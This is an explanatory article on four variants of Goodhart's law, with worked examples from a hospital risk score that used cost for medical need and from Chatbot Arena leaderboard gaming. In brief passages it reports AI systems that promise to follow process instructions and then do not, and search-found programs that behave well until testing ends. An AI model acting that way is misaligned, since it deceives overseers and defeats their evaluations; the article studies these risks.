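# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects in deployed AI systems

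## Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

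Goodhart was thinking of central banks, which began to base policy on the money supply in the early 1970s. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate whose past relationship with national income looked steadiest. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's repost of what reads as his encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The remark still spread, first through the social sciences and later into machine learning, where developers can rarely measure what they want from a system and so train or choose it by a number they can compute.

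Goodhart's law can cover several different failures. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished four of them in 2017: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave them small formal models and subdivided some of them. Researchers still use the labels. For example, *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a paper on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, presents its first theorem as a case of the regressional variant.

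### The setting

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a system that can be in many states. Each state has a value G, the goal, which is what the person in charge (the "regulator") wants, and a value M, the proxy, which is what the regulator can measure. The regulator cannot see G and has to act on M alone. In the simplest version, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the states in which M is at least c.

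"Optimization pressure" here means how hard someone searches for high values of a measure M. A company applies it by interviewing only applicants above a certain test score. A developer does something similar by having a language model write a hundred answers to a question and keeping the one that an automatic grader scores highest. Raising the company's threshold, or generating ten thousand answers instead of a hundred, increases the pressure.

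Both of these are examples of selection, in which the regulator chooses among existing options without changing them. Intervention means acting on the world to change M, as the company would do if it coached its applicants for the test. Selection alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. A causal failure requires an intervention, and an adversarial one requires another agent with a different goal.

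### Regressional Goodhart

The model is M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. A regulator who selects for high M therefore selects for both high G and high noise. In Garrabrant's running example, height helps a basketball player, but the best player at the time he wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

Suppose G and the noise are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an option has M = G + noise = 4. It might have G = 4 and no noise, G = 2 and noise of 2, or any other pair that adds up to 4. Large deviations are very rare under a bell curve, so two moderate deviations are much more likely than one very large one. The probability density of a pair (G, noise) is proportional to exp(−(G² + noise²)/2), which gives e⁻⁸ for (4, 0) and e⁻⁴ for (2, 2), about 55 times as much.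 The even split is the most likely and, by symmetry, also the average. The expected G is therefore 2, half of what a regulator would expect from taking the score at face value.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for a normally distributed goal with independent, normally distributed noise:

E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[noise]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

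The final fraction is the share of the variance in M that comes from G. It is one half when the variances are equal, as in the example. If the noise has a variance of 4, the fraction is one fifth, and an option with M = 4 has an expected G of only 0.8.

This fraction stays above zero however noisy the proxy M is, as long as the goal G varies, so the expected goal always rises with the proxy. If the goal and the noise have equal variances, proxy values of 2, 4 and 8 correspond to expected goals of 1, 2 and 4, and the shortfall grows from 1 to 4. A regulator who pushes M higher still gets more G on average, but the gain in G is smaller than the increase in M.

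The popular wording is half true even here. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) consider only the options above the threshold and let the threshold rise. The correlation between G and M within that group shrinks towards zero, because the options cluster just above the threshold and the noise swamps the small differences between them. The group's average G still rises in proportion to the threshold, by the same fraction as before. They call this "benign" Goodhart, which seems fair, since M is still a good way to select the group even though it has become a bad way to rank the options within it.

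Garrabrant recommends still choosing the option with the highest M, but expecting less from it and looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. A regulator who also needs an accurate estimate of G can apply the formula, or check the chosen option against a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's. Machine learning researchers do the latter when they hold back some of their data for testing.

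The advice to take the highest score depends on the shape of the noise. Abram Demski and Garrabrant give an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Let G have variance 1 as before, but let the noise be always exactly +10 or −10, with even odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly means G = 1, while a score of −8 almost certainly means G = 2, so the lower score belongs to the better option. A regulator who knows about the two-sided noise can remove nearly all of it with a Bayesian estimate, which weighs each score against what was likely beforehand. Taking the top score ignores that information. However, Bayesian estimates often require too much computation, and they are trustworthy only if their assumptions fit the world.

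### Extremal Goodhart

Very high values of M may occur only in unusual states, where the relationship the regulator observed between M and G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. A scout extrapolating from ordinary tall people would have wrongly predicted that he would excel at basketball.

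Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In *model insufficiency*, one relationship holds throughout, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it whose error is small in the observed range. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/100 and all the data lie between M = 0 and M = 5. The squared term is at most 0.25 in that range, so the simple rule G = M fits well. Selection on M then moves the system to values where the squared term matters. G peaks at 25 when M reaches 50 and falls back to zero by M = 100.

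In a *change of regime*, the relationship differs on the two sides of a boundary, with G = M + x when M is at most a and G = M + y when M is above a. Their example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Measured wind speed may predict storm damage well up to that point and badly beyond it. Studying the ordinary range more carefully could in principle reveal a neglected squared term, but it would not reveal the relationship beyond the boundary to someone who has no observations from there.

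Garrabrant also gives a geometrical example that shows how this differs from the regressional case. G and M follow correlated bell curves, and only points inside a large circle around the center are allowed. In a search over a moderate number of points, the one with the highest M usually has a high G too. In a long enough search, the point with the highest M is at the edge of the circle, where M reaches its maximum and G is roughly zero, because the limit on possible points now determines the outcome instead of the correlation. Without the circle, only the regressional shortfall would remain.

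Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* that a regulator who optimizes weakly may see no warning of a breakdown. They compare regressional errors to interpolation and extremal errors to extrapolation, since regressional errors arise inside the range of past experience and extremal errors arise outside it.

The remedy is to optimize less hard, and Garrabrant names two techniques for doing so. Regularization adds a penalty to the score, typically for complicated or outlying solutions. Quantilization starts from a collection of options that the regulator trusts on average, ranks them by M, and picks at random from the top fraction f instead of taking the best. If the average error across the trusted collection is at most c, the expected overestimate among the chosen options is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error sits in that top fraction. With an average error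 of 0.05, choosing from the top 10% limits the expected overestimate to 0.5, and choosing from the top 1% raises the limit to 5. A smaller f therefore gives higher scores but also higher risk. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge open questions, including where a trusted collection would come from and how anyone would estimate c.

### Causal Goodhart

Here the regulator raises M through a causal path that does not include G. Garrabrant's basketball example reverses the roles, making height the goal and basketball skill the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball skill correlates with height and starts practicing. Practice improves their skill but does not make them taller.

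*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an example closer to Goodhart's own concerns. Sales of wedding rings really do predict births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales would not slow population growth, because people can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort such interventions by where they strike.

- *A shared cause.* Something else drives both M and G, and the regulator changes that. Suppose a teacher drills general test-taking skill because it lifts results on two different tests. Both results may well rise. But once every pupil has the skill, it no longer accounts for any of the differences between pupils, so one result predicts the other less well than it did. The outcome need not be worse than before. It does mean that further pushing on the same measure may do little good, or some harm.
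- *An intermediary.* G affects some X, and X affects M. An infection causes a fever and the fever raises the thermometer reading, so a drug that only lowers the fever improves the reading and leaves the infection alone.
- *The metric itself.* The teacher alters the grades, or the patient cools the thermometer. The reading changes and nothing else does.

These effects can occur even when the planner understands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who understands wind perfectly well but builds so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. Building them changes the relationship between the site and the energy it yields.

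Garrabrant's test for the causal variant is whether the problem disappears when the regulator only selects cases that already have a high proxy value, instead of producing them. Most patients who happen to have a normal temperature are free of infection, but patients whose temperature is normal because of a drug may still be infected. A regulator with a completely wrong causal theory can therefore avoid causal Goodhart by only selecting, though Manheim and Garrabrant add that the wrong theory can still cause harm through regressional or extremal effects.

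Where possible, the regulator should therefore choose among existing options by their M and leave M alone. Choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs is safe in this respect, because the choice does not alter how well the algorithm performs. If the regulator has to act on M, it should first work out the causal structure and check that raising M raises G. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, since most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. That reason applies much less to systems that reorder what millions of people read or that carry out long tasks on a computer.

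### Adversarial Goodhart

Professional basketball teams want ability and use height as a proxy for it. Aspiring players want a contract and know what the teams measure, so they may lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this adversarial effect the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark, and Goodhart's later work fits that reading.

In the type that Manheim and Garrabrant call *adversarial misalignment*, an agent has its own goal from the start and exploits the regulator's selection. In their model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is error. The agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then selects for M_A = G_A × X, its own goal multiplied by the regulator's error. If X averages zero, M_A is uncorrelated with G_A across all possible states. But the regulator keeps only the states with high M_R, where X is mostly positive,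 so among those states a high M_A goes with a high G_A.

In a *cobra effect*, the regulator creates the agent's motive by offering an incentive that adds the regulator's metric, M_R, to the agent's existing goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill and hand in. The breeders raised the number of dead cobras handed in through a cause the officials had not considered. An agent can also create a cobra effect without exploiting an overlooked cause, by searching so hard for high M_R that regressional or extremal errors dominate.

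An adversary thus works through the other three mechanisms, and the adversarial label describes who is acting and why more than how the proxy diverges from the goal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raised this early on as a possible weakness. Classifying by actor has odd consequences for borderline cases. A teacher who changes grades commits causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is an employee whom somebody else judges by those grades.

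Garrabrant suggests only two remedies. One is to keep the proxy secret. This may work against ordinary people, as when an employer does not tell staff how it evaluates them, but he doubts that it would work against a much more intelligent adversary. The other is to use a proxy so simple, and have the regulator optimize it so hard, that adversaries have no room to influence the result, but he says this is not a good plan.

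A regulator can do more when it knows what manipulation costs. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it. The people it scores can then inflate their inputs at a cost. If the formula gives an input the weight β and inflating it by an amount a costs (k/2)a², the best amount to add is β/k, which raises the prediction by β²/k. With a weight of 2 and k = 1, everyone adds 2 to the input and gains 4 points. Because everyone gains the same, the statistician can subtract 4 from every prediction and be accurate again. People must still inflate their inputs to avoid falling behind, so they bear the cost and gain nothing. The correction also depends heavily on everyone facing the same known costs. Hennessy and Goodhart cite related work in which differences between agents make the bias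 impossible to remove.

### Four questions for a real case

The labels are useful to the extent that they point to the right remedy, and mixing them up can do harm. Discounting a high score is a sensible response to noise. But it doesn't help if the goal falls as the score rises, because the option with the highest score is still the wrong choice. Discounting can also encourage exaggeration, since a team that subtracts an inch from every stated height gives players a reason to add another inch.

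1. **Was the proxy selected for, intervened on, or neither?** If the regulator only chose among existing options, the causal variant drops out. "Neither" is a real possibility too. An organization may adopt a poor measure and be wrong from the first day, before anyone has pushed on it. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization *causes* the relationship to collapse, and a measure that never tracked the goal does not obviously qualify.

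2. **Would the gap vanish if high-proxy cases were merely found and not produced?** This is Garrabrant's test. A "yes" points to a causal failure, whether the regulator or an adversary did the intervening. A gap that remains points to noise or to unfamiliar territory. For an AI system the test is often only a thought experiment, since nobody can go out and find a naturally occurring system with the same score.

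3. **As the proxy rises, does the goal keep rising more slowly, or does it fall?** Under the bell-curve model the goal can only rise. Gao and colleagues reason from this in their own experiments: the goal first rose and then fell, so either the noise broke the model's assumptions or some other variant was at work. The first possibility deserves to be taken seriously, because noise that depends on the goal can produce a fall all by itself. When the two covary, the fraction in the formula becomes (Var(G) + Cov) / (Var(G) + Var(noise) + 2Cov). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that G varies more than the noise, which keeps this positive. Without that assumption it can turn negative: a goal with variance 1, noise with variance 4 and a covariance of −1.5 give −0.25, so every 4 points of proxy *cost* a point of goal, with nothing but bell curves involved. There is a practical difficulty as well. Answering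 the question takes some separate and usually more expensive look at G, such as an audit or a later outcome, and many organizations never take one.

4. **Did anyone with another goal act on knowledge of the proxy?** Both parts matter. Wadlow's height would have misled a scout without Wadlow intending anything, whereas a player who lies to the scout knows what the scout is measuring. The somebody need not be a person or a company. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that a search through a large enough space of possible programs or plans is bound to come across some that carry out adversarial strategies, and that such adversaries would have reason to behave well until the testing is over.

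## A hospital risk score that used cost to stand for medical need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict which patients need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted the cost of a patient's care, which tended to be lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

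The goal G is medical need, and the proxy M is predicted cost. The optimization pressure was light because a hospital only had to select the top few percent of an existing list of patients.

### The study

Outside researchers can rarely see how commercial software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, predictions and outcomes for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance.

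The software calculated a score each year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

To measure health separately from cost, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 on average and white patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that, at any level of the score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

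The score nevertheless predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the predictions against actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

The link between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. Comparing average costs alone would have hidden this, because Black patients in the sample were sicker (1.9 chronic conditions on average against 1.2) and cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish the reasons, but they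 point to earlier research on practical barriers such as transport and child care, and on discrimination and mistrust of the health system.

### Two patients with the same need

Suppose each chronic condition requires $2,500 of care a year, and a program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Patients A and B both have four conditions. A gets all the care she needs and costs $10,000. B has no car and cannot easily leave work, so he gets only 70% of the care he needs and costs $7,000. Even if the software predicts both costs perfectly, the program will admit A and reject B.

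B would need a fifth condition, which would raise his medical costs to $8,750, to get into the program. More data or a better algorithm would not help him, because the prediction is already exact. Lowering the threshold to $7,000 would admit him, but it would also admit patients with A's access to care and only three conditions, who cost $7,500 and would still rank above him. To treat A and B alike, the program has to rank patients by something other than cost.

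### Changing what the software predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated a program without the racial gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result is an ideal because the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance.

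The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, differing only in their label, the outcome a model learns to predict. The labels were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each label, among patients who were not in the training data.

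| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way also accounted for more illness, though less of the spending. A team that judged the three models by how well they found expensive patients would have picked the one that selected the fewest Black patients.

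Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their choices did little to correct the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the data or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

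### The four questions

The hospital selected patients by predicted cost and did not try to raise anyone's costs, so the causal variant does not apply. Garrabrant's test gives the same result, since the hospital only identified its high-scoring patients and the gap between cost and medical need was still present.

Need also kept rising with the score among both Black and white patients. White patients averaged 1.2 chronic conditions across the whole sample and 3.8 at the 97th percentile, while Black patients averaged 1.9 and 4.8. Nothing suggests that need began to fall at the highest scores.

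The study gives no sign that anyone ran up medical bills to look needy, but people may behave differently when a score affects payments. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, adjusts its payments to private insurers with a similar score, which predicts cost from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. An insurer can raise the score by recording more diagnoses or more serious ones, a form of adversarial Goodhart known as upcoding. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that upcoding costs Medicare $49 billion a year.

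For the hospital, the remaining candidates are regressional Goodhart and no Goodhart effect at all.

### A Goodhart effect or a bad measure?

Manheim and Garrabrant have a model that supports the regressional reading. In an *ignored additional cause*, the metric depends on the goal and also on a factor X that the regulator has overlooked:

M = G + X + noise

In the hospital case, X is access to care. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the case similarly and warns that anyone who models health need without observing access has to work out how access affects cost and how ethnicity affects access.

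If X varies like the error the regulator already assumed, it adds noise and increases the regressional shortfall. If X has a different distribution, Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, a form of extremal Goodhart. A hospital that applies the same threshold to everyone assumes that errors average out equally for all patients, but Black patients had less access to care on average. On a strict reading, the case would therefore be extremal, although that seems an odd name for an error that was present at every level of the score.

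The alternative view is that cost was a bad measure of need from the start. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* takes this view and calls the decisive problem "a misalignment between target and proxy". Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect also supports it, since cost was already a faulty guide to need before the hospital used it to select patients.

A small example with two equally large groups shows how the two readings differ. In both groups, need and noise follow the same bell curves as in the earlier regressional example. X is 0 for everyone in the first group and −1 for everyone in the second. A score of 4 implies an expected need of 2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, while a score of 0 implies 0 and 0.5. In both groups, expected need falls short of a high score, which is the usual regressional effect. The half-point gap between the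 groups is the same at every score, so selection does not create it.

Raising the threshold changes who gets in. For every 100 people admitted from the first group, a threshold of 0 admits 48 from the second, a threshold of 2 admits 22, and a threshold of 4 admits 9. A measure can therefore be equally wrong at every score and still do more harm as the threshold rises, so growing harm alone doesn't prove that optimization made the measure less accurate.

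Comparing the gap in illness between Black and white patients at low, middling and high scores would give better evidence. If the gap appeared only near the top, selecting patients with high scores would have put the hospital in a range where cost no longer tracked need. Obermeyer and colleagues found Black patients in worse health at any level of the score, and the $1,801 difference in cost they report is an average over the whole sample. Data from before hospitals used such scores would be better still. The study has none, but it notes that researchers had known about lower spending on Black patients with equal need for at least two decades, so the score in use in 2013 can hardly have caused the difference.

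Using the score could still have caused a real Goodhart effect. The extra-care programs raise some kinds of spending, such as primary care and help at home, so enrolled patients might get higher scores the following year, widening the gap between them and equally sick patients who were not enrolled. Cost would then become a worse measure of need because the hospital selected on it. The study does not test this, but any effect on the whole sample was probably small, since only 1.3% of patients in it were enrolled.

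On this evidence, the racial gap came from a badly chosen measure, though a regressional shortfall probably also existed for patients of both races. An organization can catch a measure that is wrong from the start by comparing it with the goal in existing data for each group before using it. That check could miss a measure that stops tracking the goal only under optimization. Optimizing less hard helps against extremal Goodhart, but a lower threshold at the hospital would have left patients with equal scores just as unequal in health.

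### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Health systems and insurers still rely on predicted cost. Medicare's score helped set payments for at least 65 million Americans in 2024. Shenfeld and colleagues built a machine learning model, Franklin, that predicts cost from the same inputs. It explains 44% of the variance in costs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 15% for Medicare's score. Franklin places 15.8% of Black patients and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, up from 10.1% and 12.2% under Medicare's score. Franklin's percentages are very close to the 16.0% and 23.1% of these patients who were in the lowest tenth of actual spending.

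As in the example of patients A and B, better prediction reproduces unequal spending more faithfully. The comparison has no separate measure of health, so some of these patients may cost little because they are healthy. But Shenfeld and colleagues note that minority patients are known to have lower spending at similar levels of clinical risk. Cost is a more natural target for Medicare than for the hospital because Medicare wants to pay insurers roughly what their members will cost.

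*Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* discusses one proposed repair, fair regression, which looks for a formula that fits well both overall and for marginalized groups. A closer fit to each group's actual spending would not have helped at the hospital, because the score already predicted spending about equally well for both races. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose a metric for finding bias in the data that developers use to build a model.

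A more basic objection is that even a perfect measure of need might select the wrong patients. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain most from extra care. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) questions a similar assumption in Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes. Medicaid programs still typically choose patients by predicted cost or hospital use. But a comatose patient on a ventilator may be very expensive to treat and gain little from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin may gain a lot.

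Sheth and colleagues followed 9,266 patients at two groups of clinics in Washington State. One group ranked patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the program was likely to reduce that risk. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Patients at the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months, against an expected 187.5.

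A reduction of about half is very large, and there are reasons to doubt its size. The clinics switched when they were ready, without random assignment, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provided the care. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Only about 31% of patients took part in the program, and those who did had 208.4 fewer visits and stays. Averaged over all patients, that comes to about 64, well short of 92.4. The difference in who came first on the two lists is more convincing than the size of the benefit. Both groups of clinics also drew only on the 30% of patients with the highest predicted hospital use, so patients below that cutoff missed out under either ranking, however much the program might have helped them.

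## Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many tested versions

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI chatbots by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models without knowing which they are, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site began in 2023 as an academic project. The organization that runs it was called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena. Developers began citing their leaderboard rank when they launched a model. Some also tested many unreleased versions there and published the score of only one.

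The goal G is how useful a model is to its eventual users, and the proxy M is its Arena score. The optimization pressure is much stronger than at the hospital, which selected the top few percent of an existing list. A developer can train candidates to please the voters, make as many as it likes, and keep one.

### How votes become a score

A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, since some models meet tougher opponents than others. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that sports rankings also use. It gives each chatbot i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

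P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. A second formula puts them on the scale that the leaderboard shows:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × ln θ

Only the differences between scores matter. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the votes, a lead of 100 means 64%, and a lead of 10 means just over 51%.

Every score contains some chance error because a model gets a limited number of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the typical size of this error, the standard error, is about 347/√n points after n votes for a model that meets evenly matched opponents. That is about 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 points at 3,000.

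### Private testing before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million comparisons (the site calls them battles) and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. To find unreleased versions, they also collected battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 Meta versions on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. Models can misidentify their developer, so the counts are approximate. Another important limitation is that the researchers never saw the private scores.

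"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the benefit of private testing with a simulation and an experiment on Arena. In the simulation, a developer who tested 20 versions and published the best gained about 50 points. For the experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

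The Aya models belong to Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employed eight of the thirteen authors. The paper discloses this and says the project grew out of Cohere's experience submitting models.

Arena replied that private testing has a small effect, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes each, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It saw nothing unusual in the scores of the two identical copies because they lay within each other's error margins. It also denied favoring a few large companies under an unstated policy. It wrote that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. Singh and colleagues had found no private versions from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could submit them.

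### How much the best of many versions gains

Suppose a developer submits N equally good versions. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will exceed the average by an amount that depends only on N and the standard error. The table gives the expected amount if the errors follow a bell curve.

| Versions tested | Lead in standard errors | Lead at 1,000 votes each | Lead at 3,000 votes each |
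|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

This lead is entirely due to luck, which makes it the simplest form of the regressional effect. The developer chooses the version that happened to get the most favorable votes, and with new votes its score would, on average, fall back to the level of the others.

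The scores of the identical copies are consistent with this. Their error margins were roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, as is usual, the standard error was about 11 points, and two such scores should differ by about 12 points on average. A gap of 17 or more would happen by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Arena is therefore right that the experiment found only noise. But a developer who publishes the better of two noisy scores still gains from the noise, which is what Singh and colleagues set out to show.

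The two sides also nearly agree on the size of this effect. For 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, the table gives 14 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 in an appendix because they use the approximation √(2 ln N), which overestimates the effect for numbers like these. Arena's 11 points would follow from a standard error of about 5 instead of 6.3.

The much larger figure of 50 points is based instead on the assumption that voters really do like some versions more than others. For the best of 20 to lead by 50 points, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27. Chance accounts for only 6.3 of that at 3,000 votes, so the real differences must have a standard deviation of about 26 (variances add, and 26² + 6.3² is about 27²). A gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, which a summary in the same paper still mentions, would require a standard deviation of 65. In its technical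 note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena complains that the choice of standard deviation determines the simulation's results. The complaint seems fair, since the researchers had no private scores from which to estimate it.

The formula for regressional Goodhart divides the 50 points into luck and real superiority. Real differences account for 26² / (26² + 6.3²), or 94%, of the variance, so about 47 of the 50 points are a real advantage over the average version and 3 are luck. Luck contributes less when the real differences are larger, because the winner then usually wins by being better. Chance adds about 13 points to the best of 27 equal versions, but only about 4 if the versions have a real spread of 20 points.

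Singh and colleagues measure the lead from the average version, call all of it selection bias, and write that it does not vanish even with unlimited votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* measures from the published version's true score, so it counts only the part due to chance, and it describes choosing the better version as part of a benchmark's job. Someone deciding whether to use the published model should care about the second measure, which puts the bias at a few points. Singh and colleagues' larger number matters for fairness between companies, because a developer that tests 27 versions will tend to outrank an equally capable one that tests a single version, even with enough votes to remove the effect of chance.

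Neither calculation measures usefulness, though, because a "real" difference here means that voters on the site would keep preferring one version. Suppose the 20-point spread comes equally from usefulness and from a pleasing manner that doesn't affect usefulness. The best of 50 versions would then beat the average by about 47 points, of which 21 would come from usefulness, 21 from manner and 4 from luck (figures rounded). Fresh votes would remove the 4 points from luck but not the 21 from manner, because new voters tend to like the same things as the old ones. The same arithmetic applies when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one an automatic grader scores highest.

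### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted the larger one, Maverick, partly by citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which put that version second. The downloadable version was different. After users noticed this, Arena tested the downloadable version too, and it scored about 1273. By April 12 it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

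A gap of 144 points means the experimental version would win about 70% of votes against the released one. Luck in choosing among versions can explain very little of this gap. Arena used to list models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, which gives a standard error of 7.8 points. With that error, the best of 27 equally good versions would lead by about 16 points, a ninth of the gap. Luck could produce all 144 points only if Meta had chosen using about 23 votes per version.

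The experimental Maverick also kept its high score, so voters did prefer the model. An example ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which includes a model from late May 2025, still places it between Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an interval of about 8 points either way.

Deliberate tuning is a better explanation for the experimental version's high rank than Meta simply finding an unusually popular version among its 27. If the released model was about average for the group, selection alone would require a real spread between versions of roughly 72 points, which is half the score gap between 2nd and 32nd place and very large for versions of one model. Arena pointed to tuning at the time. In a statement of April 8 that Willison (2025) reproduces, it described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer.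 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports.

### Winning votes through style

The tuning presumably worked in part through presentation. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, and The Decoder notes that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

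Arena already had a way to estimate how much such things affect votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), so 20 extra tokens (pieces of words) count for a lot if the answers have 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing if they have 500 and 520. The fit estimates a strength for each feature, much as it does for each model, and the models' scores then reflect what these features do not account for.

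Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as normalization usually implies, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gets a boost of about 43 points. When the fit included all four features, Grok-2 mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

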